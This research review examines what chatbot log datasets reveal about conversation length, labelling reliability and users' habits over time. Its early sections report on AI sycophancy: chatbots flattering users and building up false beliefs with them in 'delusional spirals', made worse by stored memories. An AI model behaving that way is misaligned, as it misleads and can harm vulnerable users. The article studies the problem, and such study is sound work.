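# What large chat log datasets reveal about long conversations with chatbots

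## What a chat log records and how conversation length is counted

A chat log is the stored text of an exchange between a person and a chatbot, usually with details such as the time of each message and the name of the model that replied. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue the text they are given. Researchers have had large collections of chat logs since 2023, and much of the early work classified what people ask chatbots for. More recently, researchers have studied people who talk to a chatbot for weeks or months, to find out whether some of them come to rely on it emotionally or believe false things.

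*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence, following the DSM, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. A delusional spiral is a run of exchanges in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. Researchers often suspect that sycophancy contributes to these spirals. In AI research, the term means a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. A log can show that a user wrote something false and that the chatbot praised it, but it is much harder to tell from a transcript whether the user firmly believed it or was playing with an idea.

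### What the record holds and what it leaves out

Researchers get chat log data in three ways. Some research groups have offered free chatbots and released the conversations with users' consent. Companies analyse the far larger logs of their own products by machine and publish totals. Some users donate their own chat histories.

Even the two best-known public datasets record different details. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations, each with an identifying number, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of an automatic moderation filter. It has no times or user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026), a study of chatbots' refusals, points out, so nobody can tell from it whether two conversations came from the same person. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) includes timestamps, browser details, country and state, and a hashed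 IP address, a scrambled network address that can stand in roughly for a user. The largest public version of WildChat contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbots' response times, so some of the most troubled conversations may be missing.

Companies can follow a user more reliably. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses Bing Copilot records that identify each user by account logins and cookies. Donated logs vary in format. Moore and colleagues studied logs from 19 people, who sent official ChatGPT exports, PDFs and Word files. The PDFs don't include message times.

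None of these records shows what else is happening in the user's life. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found a small group of heavy users whose conversations grew more emotional over time, but could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives had caused the change. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses or data on mental health outcomes, and they warn that a log often covers only part of a user's history with chatbots. A log from one app, for example, leaves out the user's conversations in another.

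Chat logs can also omit text that a chatbot's memory brings in from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings in ChatGPT, one for details that the user has asked it to keep and one that lets it draw on past chats. According to a separate OpenAI help page, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. In the three memory systems that *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests for sycophancy, software extracts short snippets from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user starts another, and inserts them into the model's input. A log of the second conversation may not include the inserted text, so a researcher may see a flattering reply and miss part of what produced it. Using two weeks of real interaction history from 38 users, Jain and Park (2025) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy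 in LLMs* that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Messages, turns, conversations and return visits

A message is one piece of text from either side. A turn is a user's message and the chatbot's reply, or roughly two messages. A conversation is one thread of turns, which the user may leave and resume hours or days later. A return visit is a new conversation that the same user starts later.

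Published studies do not all count this way. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports 1,498,473 "user turns" and the same number of "assistant turns" in the 777,453 English conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M. That comes to 1.9 turns per conversation if a turn is an exchange, and 3.9 if every message counts as one. Both figures are correct, but comparing one study's exchanges with another's messages gives an error of a factor of two.

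Researchers sometimes have to decide where a conversation begins and ends. WildChat's server stored single turns, each containing all the earlier text of its thread. Zhao and colleagues joined 2.7 million of these into about 1.05 million conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser details. ChatGPT's export stores a conversation as a tree, which branches whenever a user edits a message or asks for a fresh reply. Moore and colleagues followed the branch that the export marked as current or, where it marked none, the deepest one. They also left out hidden entries, which users never see but which can influence the replies. Their 19 participants also had different habits. One had 984 conversations, while five others each supplied a single long one.

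Counting return visits depends entirely on how a dataset identifies users. Hundreds of people in an office or university may share one IP address, and one person's address can change. Zhao and colleagues saw addresses change in the middle of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson call hashed IP addresses far less reliable than Copilot's logins and cookies, and they interpret their own user-level results from WildChat with caution.

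The choice of unit matters most when conversation lengths are very uneven. In an invented log of 100 conversations, 99 have 2 turns and one has 200, so the long conversation holds just over half of the 398 turns. The mean length is 3.98 turns, though no conversation has that length, and the median, the length of the conversation in the middle of the ranking, is 2. A turn picked at random has about a 50% chance of coming from the long conversation, and the average length of the conversation it comes from is about 101 turns. If the chatbot uses a pet name in every turn of the long conversation and nowhere else, pet names occur in 1% of conversations and about 50% of turns.

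Sampling makes the mean even less reliable. A random sample of ten of the 100 conversations will miss the long one nine times out of ten, giving a mean of 2. When the sample includes the long one, the mean is 21.8. An average that depends this much on one conversation is a poor guide to the length of either the typical conversation or the extreme one.

In real logs, a few conversations, users or addresses can account for much of the data. The donated logs that Moore and colleagues analysed contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The mean conversation has 82 messages, but the median is 14 and the longest has 5,067. One participant wrote or received 31% of all the messages. When Hicke and Tomlinson cleaned WildChat, they dropped 3,099 hashed addresses that looked like shared networks. These were about 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, roughly a fifth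 of the total. Average length also depends on how conversations are sampled. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, conversations drawn at random by day average 4.6 messages, while a sample that deliberately includes many frequent users averages 6.0.

### Why length can matter to the model

A language model does not store a conversation between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model generates the next reply. By the fiftieth turn, that input includes 49 of the model's own replies, and their tone, assumptions and mistakes can affect the next one.

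Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call the harmful form of this "context pollution". In one example, a user asks for code that uses one method of analysing data and later asks for a different method. When its earlier answer was in the input, the model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code without that answer. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes early misreadings that persist even after the user corrects them.

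The evidence so far suggests that a model's earlier replies have little effect on its later answers on average, at least in ordinary tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished test conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model produce its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then picked 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. The effect is therefore real and comes from particular replies. The tasks, such as coding, mathematics and summarising, had right answers or fixed scoring rules. The effect may be different when a user is growing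 convinced of a personal discovery.

Later turns in a conversation don't always build on earlier ones. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of the later user messages in their sample of real conversations could stand alone. A thread of 60 unrelated questions and a thread of 60 messages about one theory have the same length in a log.

### How a language model labels messages, and how people check it

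Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages, too many to read carefully, so they used an LLM annotator, a language model that researchers instruct to label messages for a given feature. For each of 28 features, which they call codes, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash a description with examples, the message to be labeled and the three messages before it. The model returned a reason, supporting quotations and a score from 0 to 10. A message needed a score of 7 to count as a yes for most codes, and a 9 for those concerning harm and a few others. Phang and colleagues used machine labels on ChatGPT conversations partly so that no person had to read them. One of their classifiers labels whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name such as "honey" as yes, no or unsure.

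To check an annotator, researchers label a sample of messages themselves and compare the results. Moore and colleagues did this for 560 messages, with three people judging each message and the majority deciding its label. The humans found the code present in 191 messages. The annotator flagged 299, of which 183 matched the human labels. Recall, the share of true cases that the annotator finds, was 183 out of 191, or 96%. Precision, the share of its flags that are correct, was 183 out of 299, or 61%.

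Annotator and humans agreed on 78% of the messages, but some agreement comes from luck. Given how often each side said yes, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. The human raters reached 0.61 among themselves, on a version of kappa for more than two raters, so the annotator did nearly as well as seems possible on this task. No annotator can be accurate about a label on which people cannot agree, and on some tasks people agree very little. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether WildChat users had completed their tasks, their kappa was only 0.25.

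The 61% precision also overstates how well the annotator does on typical messages, because half of the 560 test messages came from those it had already flagged. In the other half, a random draw, it flagged 49 messages and was right about 19 of them, a precision of 39%. It wrongly flagged 30 of the 255 messages in that half that humans had not flagged, a false-positive rate of 11.8%. Precision falls when a feature is rare, because there are few true cases to find and many ordinary messages to flag by mistake. Results also differ widely between codes. Kappa was 0.90 for users expressing isolation and 0.03 for the chatbot expressing friendship, with only 20 test messages for each. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool for broad statistics, or as a filter before people read the messages. For suicidal and violent thoughts, they read every flagged message themselves.

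### How long conversations collect false labels

Many studies label whole conversations, and the simplest rule is to apply a label if any one message is flagged. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if the moderation filter flagged any of its messages. Phang and colleagues used the same rule for the emotional labels in their randomized trial.

The trouble is that a long conversation gives the annotator more chances to be wrong. Suppose a conversation contains no true case at all, and the annotator wrongly flags any one message with probability f. It passes that message correctly with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it passes all n messages correctly with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false flag, and hence of a false mark on the conversation, is

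1 − (1 − f)^n

| Messages in the conversation | False mark if f = 0.1% | False mark if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

An annotator that is right about 99% of innocent messages would thus mark most innocent conversations of 100 messages. At the 11.8% error rate that Moore and colleagues measured on random messages, which pools easy and hard codes, it would mark about 72% of innocent conversations of only ten messages. Moore and colleagues report most of their results by message, which avoids the problem. Real errors tend to cluster, since an annotator that mislabels a piece of fiction once will probably mislabel it again, so the share of wrongly marked conversations rises with length more slowly than the formula predicts. But it still rises, so a study that uses this rule can find that long conversations are more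 emotional, or more delusional, when they differ only in length.

If users mention loneliness in one message out of 100 regardless of how long they have been talking, long conversations will contain a mention more often than short ones, even if every message is labeled correctly. To show that something changes as a conversation goes on, researchers have to compare rates per message or stretches of equal length.

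Phang and colleagues identify this bias and correct for it by scoring each conversation by the probability that a random draw of K of its messages would include at least one flagged message. With K set at 10, a conversation of 100 messages with a single flag scores 0.1 instead of 1. When they applied the correction to their trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's because those users tended to have longer conversations. Heavier users still generally showed more emotional cues.

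## Conversation length in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Most conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M end after one question and one answer, mainly because of the kind of service that produced them. Few are long enough for length to distort their labels much, but the datasets also contain little evidence of what happens when a person talks to a chatbot for hours.

### Two free chatbot services

Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M on a free website they ran from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to any of 25 language models, either one at a time, with Vicuna as the default, or two side by side in Chatbot Arena. Nobody had to register, and the terms of use allowed the team to publish the conversations. The dataset holds one million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses. The conversations average 2.0 turns, and nearly half are with a single version of Vicuna.

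Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 by offering free access to two chatbots in exchange for users' data. One chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, and both ran on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI applications. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the team could publish what they wrote. The GPT-4 chatbot closed from July to October 2023 for lack of budget, and about three quarters of the conversations are with GPT-3.5. The first full release has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 hashed IP addresses, and the average conversation has 2.54 turns. Zhao and colleagues warn that many users probably worked in IT, and that links posted on Reddit may have overrepresented particular communities.

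A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,743,336 conversations in it, with an average of 1.7 turns. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version without toxic conversations has 3,199,860, with an average of 1.61 turns. The toxicity filter therefore removes about 1.5 million conversations, about a third of the data, but hardly changes the average length.

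### How many conversations run long

About 41% of the conversations in the original WildChat have more than one turn, and 3.7%, or roughly 38,000, have more than ten. These longer conversations have at least 11 turns each, so together they account for at least 16% of all turns in the dataset.

The same figures imply that WildChat's long conversations average between 11 and about 32 turns. The average is highest if every other conversation is as short as possible, with one turn for the 59% that are single exchanges and two for the 37.3% in between. Those would account for 1.34 of the 2.54 turns in the overall average. Dividing the remaining 1.2 turns by the 3.7% of conversations that are long gives about 32.

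Zhao and colleagues give no share above 50 or 100 turns, but for WildChat-4.8M the published statistics set a ceiling. Karnam and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.2 turns around the mean of 1.7. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the share of any distribution that can lie at least k above its mean, where σ is the standard deviation:

share ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

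A conversation of 100 turns is 98.3 turns above the mean, so at most about 0.1% of conversations, or 5,000, can be at least that long. For 50 turns, the limit is about 0.4%, or 21,000. The true numbers are probably well below these limits, because only a very artificial distribution would reach them.

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues' basic statistics give only the average conversation length, about two turns. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ThoughtTrace* that 67% of the conversations are single exchanges. Conversations of 100 turns can make up at most about 1% of the dataset, because each has 99 turns after the first, while the average conversation has about one.

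### What the longer conversations contain

Conversation length depends partly on the task. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat-4.8M by topic. Tutoring and health or self-care tied for the highest average, at 3.13 turns. Relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 turns, translation 1.35, and greetings and chitchat 1.05. People seem to stay longer when they want advice or want to think something through, but even these conversations average only about three turns.

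Coding conversations are slightly longer than average. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found code in 587,568 of the 3.2 million conversations in the version without toxic content, and these contain 1.1 million turns, or about 1.9 each. Some of that difference arises because a conversation with more replies has more chances to include code.

Longer conversations also contain more user feedback on the chatbot's work. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with feedback average 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole dataset. Some of this gap is inevitable because feedback can only appear from the second turn on. Among the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each dataset, the study found feedback in 454 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 from WildChat.

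Other conversations are longer because the user changed the subject without opening a new one. Zhao and colleagues describe a WildChat user who asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and, in the next turn, asked for a web page written in PHP. Anyone studying how a belief or mood develops first has to check that the conversation stays on one subject.

### Why the averages are so low

Neither service required an account, so returning visitors had no history tied to a login and probably started new conversations. Karnam and colleagues report that the average conversation lasts 0.2 hours in WildChat-4.8M and 16.6 hours in ChatGPT histories that 300 users donated. An average of 16.6 hours is possible only if people leave some conversations and come back to them later.

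Chatbot Arena visitors had another reason to stop early, since someone comparing two models can often tell which gives the better answer from the first pair. Zheng and colleagues list an earlier set of 33,000 Arena conversations that averaged only 1.2 turns.

Karnam and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both object that WildChat's users may also have held back because they knew researchers would publish what they wrote. This is plausible, particularly for people in distress, but neither group measured the effect on conversation length. WildChat's users were not especially reserved in other ways. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of their messages as toxic, compared with 2.9% in Yan and colleagues' collection of publicly shared chats. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration.

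Shared and changing IP addresses distort user counts, but they don't shorten conversations. Nearly 95% of the addresses in WildChat-4.8M have only one conversation, and some of those addresses must belong to people who came back from a different one.

Automated use matters more, at least in the later data. Hicke and Tomlinson call a WildChat conversation "templated" if it is one of at least 100 that begin with the same 500 characters. They found 774 such templates in the version without toxic content, covering 39% of its conversations. The most common one, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a character chatting in a group for the game Blockman Go. Others are requests to translate recipes or label names in financial text. These look like jobs that programs sent through a free service, and nearly all of the ten most common templates arrive in bursts after September 2024. Zheng and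 colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which they think scripts may have submitted in batches.

If every templated conversation had one turn, the other 61% would average (1.61 − 0.39) / 0.61, or 2.0 turns. Automated use could therefore account for a good part, but not all, of the fall from 2.54 turns in the original release. Hicke and Tomlinson think their strict definition misses other automated use, so the true effect may be larger.

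The templates may also account for part of an apparent change in what people talk about. Ma and colleagues found that self-expression, a category that includes chitchat, role play and personal reflection, rose from below 10% of Australian conversations in most months of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. They suggest that people were turning to ChatGPT for more personal matters. But the rise came when large numbers of automated prompts were entering the dataset, and the most common of these prompts is a request for playful chat.

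### Practised users and short conversations

WildChat's users also differ from the general public in what they ask for. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom they grouped by how many days each person used the service. Programming made up 14.5% of conversations even among the least active WildChat users, compared with 5.1% among the least active Copilot users. Creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively.

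The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, with 0 meaning identical. By this measure, WildChat's mix of tasks was closer to that of Copilot users active on 26 days or more (0.26) than to that of users active on 1 to 10 days (0.34). Conversation subjects showed the same pattern, at 0.19 and 0.28. The comparison covers conversations before September 2024, so the later surge in templates does not explain the pattern, although some earlier automated use remains in the data.

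Many of the tasks that practised users bring to a chatbot fit in one exchange, which may explain why a dataset full of such users contains so few long conversations. A programmer who pastes in a faulty function and describes the error may need only one reply. The same programmer can do this 20 times a week and leave 20 short conversations.

Karnam and colleagues' figures for WildChat's heaviest users support this explanation. Only 837 addresses had at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. In a random sample of 300 of them, the average address had 418 conversations but the average conversation had 2.6 turns, so a person can evidently use a chatbot for months without having long conversations. The donated ChatGPT histories, which met the same two thresholds, average 6.0 turns per conversation.

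Practice does not by itself make conversations shorter. Hicke and Tomlinson found that more active Copilot users sent more messages per conversation. In WildChat, that number showed only a jump between people active on one day and everyone else. Part of the difference between the datasets may arise because IP addresses identify users poorly, but I would also expect this pattern from a service without accounts.

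### Newer datasets

Public datasets from 2025 and 2026 contain longer conversations, though for different reasons. ShareChat, by Yan and colleagues, consists of 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude chose to make public through links, which the team found in web archives. The conversations average 4.62 turns, and some run to hundreds. Those with ChatGPT average 5.28 turns, while those with Perplexity, which works more like a search engine, average 1.41.

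| Dataset | Period covered | Conversations | Mean turns | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1 |
| WildChat | April 2023–April 2024 | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 1 |
| WildChat-4.8M without toxic conversations | April 2023–July 2025 | 3,199,860 | 1.61 | 1 |
| ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | 142,808 | 4.62 | 2 |
| ThoughtTrace | Published in 2026 | 2,155 | about 4 | 4 |

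ShareChat conversations are longer on average than WildChat conversations even when single exchanges are excluded. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) compared only English conversations in which the user replied to the chatbot at least once, and limited WildChat to users in the United States. They counted the chatbot replies that were followed by a user message. ShareChat conversations averaged 6.9 of these and WildChat conversations 3.3, or roughly 8 and 4 turns. The medians are much closer, at 3 for ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations and 2 for WildChat, so much of the difference in the averages comes from a minority of long conversations.

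ShareChat cannot show how common such conversations are, because people decide what to share. Yan and colleagues expect them to pick conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. A user might well publish a long and successful coding session but keep a long conversation about personal troubles private. A user who believes they have made a great discovery might be eager to share it, so the selection could make such conversations look either more or less common than they are.

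ThoughtTrace has the highest median in the table, but its conversations come from paid participants. Jin and colleagues asked 1,058 people to complete two tasks of their own choosing, with ten minutes for each, and to note their thoughts as they went. The time limit rules out conversations that last for hours. Participants mostly stayed on one subject, extending or deepening the previous task in 57% of their messages and beginning a completely new one in 12.5%. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), a collection of coding conversations, only 10.5% are single exchanges, but long conversations are rare there too.

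Two older collections show that the low averages do not apply to all chatbots. ShareGPT, like ShareChat, contains conversations that users selected. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found that 65.5% of them ended within ten messages, or five turns, while some had more than 700. *PIPPA* (2023) covers Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Its median conversation has 10 turns, its mean is 40.41 and its longest has 11,491. Even if each of these "turns" is a single message, the mean is about 20 exchanges, eight times WildChat's. Role play can evidently keep people talking far longer than a request for help with an essay, and general-purpose datasets contain relatively little of the longest role play.

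### What public logs can support

LMSYS-Chat-1M and the first WildChat release show how people used GPT-3.5, Vicuna and other early models on free websites in 2023 and early 2024. Conversation length can change within months. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, the number of user messages per conversation rose by about half between April and September 2024, while the number in WildChat fell slightly. An average from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to conversations with chatbots in late 2026.

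Public logs are still useful for studying what happens over five, ten or perhaps twenty turns. Biswas and Lin used them to show that users who had just disputed an answer disputed the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for users who had just accepted one, a gap of about 25 percentage points. When they shuffled the order of turns within each conversation, about 18 points remained. Most of the gap therefore arises because users dispute more answers throughout some conversations than others, and only about 6 points depend on the order of turns. The same method could help distinguish users who start with a false belief from those whose belief grows as they talk.

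Studying harmful spirals this way is much harder because there are few suitable conversations. WildChat-4.8M has at most about 5,000 conversations of 100 turns or more, and some of those will be role play or strings of unrelated questions. Researchers could show that a spiral can happen by finding one in these data, but if they found none, they would learn very little about how often spirals happen on ChatGPT, where people have accounts and can return to the same conversation for weeks.

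## Return visits and habits among the same users over time

Most addresses in WildChat appear only once, but several thousand recur often enough for researchers to follow them across conversations. Microsoft can also follow Copilot users over time, and donated ChatGPT histories go back years. Studies of these three sources seem to disagree. On WildChat and Copilot, people settle into habits early and change little afterward. In the donated histories, people increasingly treat ChatGPT as a companion and share more personal information.

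### How quickly habits form

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users, identified by hashed IP address, who each started more than three conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. These users had 139,535 conversations, with a median of eight each. The researchers looked only at the first message of each conversation and separated the task from the phrasing around it. In "can you help me write a cover letter", the task is "write a cover letter" and the phrasing is "can you help me". They then used a language model to turn each part into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Similar texts get vectors that are close together, so the distance between two vectors measures how much two phrasings differ.

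The 2,032 most persistent users had at least ten conversations over at least 15 days. They kept bringing new kinds of task but soon stopped inventing new ways to ask. After i conversations, the average user had reached roughly these totals:

kinds of task ≈ 0.645 i + 0.898

kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 log(i + 0.768) + 0.450

By the twentieth conversation, a user has brought about 14 kinds of task and used between three and four kinds of phrasing. Each user's consecutive phrasings also grew more alike. Shuffling the order of each user's conversations almost eliminated this trend, so it isn't merely a result of only heavy users having a twentieth conversation.

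Users tend to keep using words from their first few conversations. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five opening messages wrote it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of this to early experience with the chatbot, based on a regression that gives each user a separate baseline. But whether a user wrote "please" early on does not change over time, so the regression cannot fully separate the effect of the first conversations from the user's ordinary politeness.

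Their measure of retention is the number of days a user goes on using the service after the first few conversations. They estimated it with a Weibull accelerated failure time model, a form of survival analysis that estimates how much a factor lengthens or shortens the time until an event, in this case the user's last visit:

log(T) = β₀ + β₁d + σε

Here T is the remaining days of use, d is the average distance between the phrasings in a user's first conversations, and ε is random variation. With the first four conversations, β₁ is 5.45, so a user whose d is 0.01 higher can expect 5.6% more remaining days of use (e^0.0545 ≈ 1.056). The increase is 4.7% using the first three conversations and 5.9% using the first five. For scale, two consecutive phrasings from the same user typically differ by about 0.1.

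Zhu and colleagues do not claim that varied phrasing makes people stay. Someone with many uses for a chatbot has reason both to phrase requests in different ways and to return. Identifying users by hashed address could also produce the correlation, even if no individual behaves this way. An office that shares one address will show varied phrasing from the start and remain active for months, while a script that sends near-identical prompts in one burst will do neither. A person whose address changes will also appear to have stopped using the chatbot.

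The team also had a language model sort the requests into six types, then measured how much each user's phrasing for one type differed from that user's phrasing for the others. Requests for social and emotional support differed most, by nearly twice as much as randomly chosen conversations and over 25% more than coding, the next highest type. People evidently write differently when they want comfort or company, starting with their first message. But this compares kinds of conversation, so it does not show whether users seek support more often the longer they use the chatbot.

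### New users and changing users

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users from April through September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used the service in the previous three months so that most would be new. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more. They split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

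Individual Copilot users changed little over time. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. Changes across Copilot's whole user population were about three times as large, and the gaps between rarely and frequently active users were about ten times as large. Users who later became heavy users already wrote more complex messages in their early conversations.

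The Copilot population changed mainly because new people arrived with different habits. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this with users active on only one to four days, who had little time to change. Those who started later in the six months resembled the later population. The monthly averages alone would have made it look as if Copilot users were learning to write more elaborate requests. Messages per conversation rose across Copilot as a whole but fell over time among people active on 11 to 25 days.

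ChatGPT users seem to change their habits more. The economist David Deming, who worked with OpenAI on a large study of ChatGPT use, reports in a 2025 post in the newsletter forklightning that the number of messages unrelated to work grew eightfold in the year from June 2024. More than two thirds of that growth came from increased use within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, and the rest came from new users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes the growth within such groups to better models and to people discovering new uses.

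*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task figure counts every kind a person has ever tried, so it can never fall. The message figure comes from accounts opened from 15 October 2025 onward and followed until 31 May 2026, so only those opened in the first six or seven weeks could reach six months. OpenAI does not say whether people who stopped using ChatGPT count as sending zero messages or are left out of the average.

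### Who stays and who leaves

The average number of messages per user can rise even if nobody's habits change, because users who quit are no longer counted. Suppose 80 of 100 new users send two messages a day and the other 20 send ten, for an average of 3.6. If 60 of the lighter users leave, the remaining 40 average six messages a day, though each sends as many as before. This effect, called survivorship bias, makes a difference between the people who stay and those who leave look like a change over time.

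Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, studied posts and comments on the discussion site Reddit from 2007 to 2014. Users who had been on the site longer posted more per month on average because less active users had left early. When the team grouped users by the year they joined and how long they stayed, those who stayed longest had been more active from the start. The site-wide average was even more misleading for comment length. It fell over time, although comments by users who joined in any given year grew longer after an initial drop.

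*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes a related mistake in research on how information spreads online. Each further exposure to an item made a given user more likely to share it, but the users with the most exposures were less responsive to begin with, so repeated exposure seemed to make people less likely to share. A study of chatbots could make the same mistake by comparing the thousandth message of heavy users with the tenth message of everyone else.

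Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who have used its chatbot Claude for longer attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. Anthropic attributes this to habits and strategies that experienced users have developed. Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that these users may instead have differed from others since their first day. Deming's analysis groups users by sign-up date, which removes the effect of new users joining but not of existing users leaving. Hicke and Tomlinson remove both effects by comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour.

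### More personal conversations in donated histories

Karnam and colleagues collected 138,231 ChatGPT conversations from 300 people, who used their legal right to a copy of their data and received $5 for the conversations. The histories contain 825,672 turns and run from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 WildChat addresses, about 0.03% of all addresses in that dataset, met the same two conditions.

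The donated conversations have more turns than conversations from a sample of those addresses (6.0 versus 2.6) and last much longer (16.6 hours on average versus 0.4). A few threads that people reopened much later probably account for most of the difference in duration, since the standard deviation of the donated durations is 198.7 hours, twelve times the mean. The mean and standard deviation would be about the same if 0.7% of conversations lasted 100 days and the rest ended immediately.

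Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label each turn by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion. The share of participants with at least one companion turn in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Over the same period, companion turns rose from an average of 5.7% of a participant's turns to 9.1%. The second measure is better because people who write more in a month have more chances to produce at least one companion turn. Role play made up 43.3% of companion use and mental health 24.3%, so a companion turn doesn't necessarily mean that someone was confiding in ChatGPT.

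The topics of conversation also changed. Health took up a 33% larger share of conversations with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, and mental health a 19% larger share, while programming's share was about half as large. The share of participants who disclosed some personal data each month was 60–70% early in the dataset and eventually passed 90%.

The largest change was in how often people followed ChatGPT's suggestions. Users followed at least one in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% afterwards. Karnam and colleagues count any follow-up question or request for information at the end of a reply as a suggestion, so a user who answers a question about their budget has followed one. Over the whole period, ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9% of turns, and users followed 43% of those suggestions. The rise therefore partly reflects ChatGPT making more suggestions, and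 users may not have become more compliant. Longer conversations also give users more chances to follow at least one.

The machine labels are uncertain. In a check of 50 conversations, GPT-4o matched the human labels 72% of the time for the user's relationship with ChatGPT and 75% for suggestions.

The entry rule affects all of these results. Participants had used ChatGPT for an average of 714 days, so the sample consists of people who found it useful or appealing enough to keep using. It leaves out people who tried ChatGPT as a companion, disliked it and left within weeks, and people who stopped early because it had harmed them. The share of companion use is therefore probably higher than among typical users. Phang and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their study of heavy voice users, whom they began tracking only after a day of unusually heavy use.

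The requirement of 100 conversations also excludes people who keep everything in one thread, even if they write in it daily for two years. Deming notes in forklightning that many people use ChatGPT in a single never-ending conversation.

Everyone in the sample stayed for at least three months, so people who quit early cannot explain the trends. People who joined later still might, because Karnam and colleagues report monthly figures for whoever was active at the time. They do not separate the effect of new participants from changes in existing participants' behavior, although Hicke and Tomlinson did so for Copilot.

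### Stable habits and growing intimacy

| | Zhu and colleagues | Hicke and Tomlinson | Karnam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Free WildChat site | Bing Copilot | ChatGPT |
| Period | April 2023–May 2024 | April–September 2024 | December 2022–January 2026 |
| Users | 7,955 | 11,905 | 300 |
| Minimum use | Four conversations | One active day | 100 conversations and 90 days |
| What they label | Opening message | Whole conversation | Mostly single turns |

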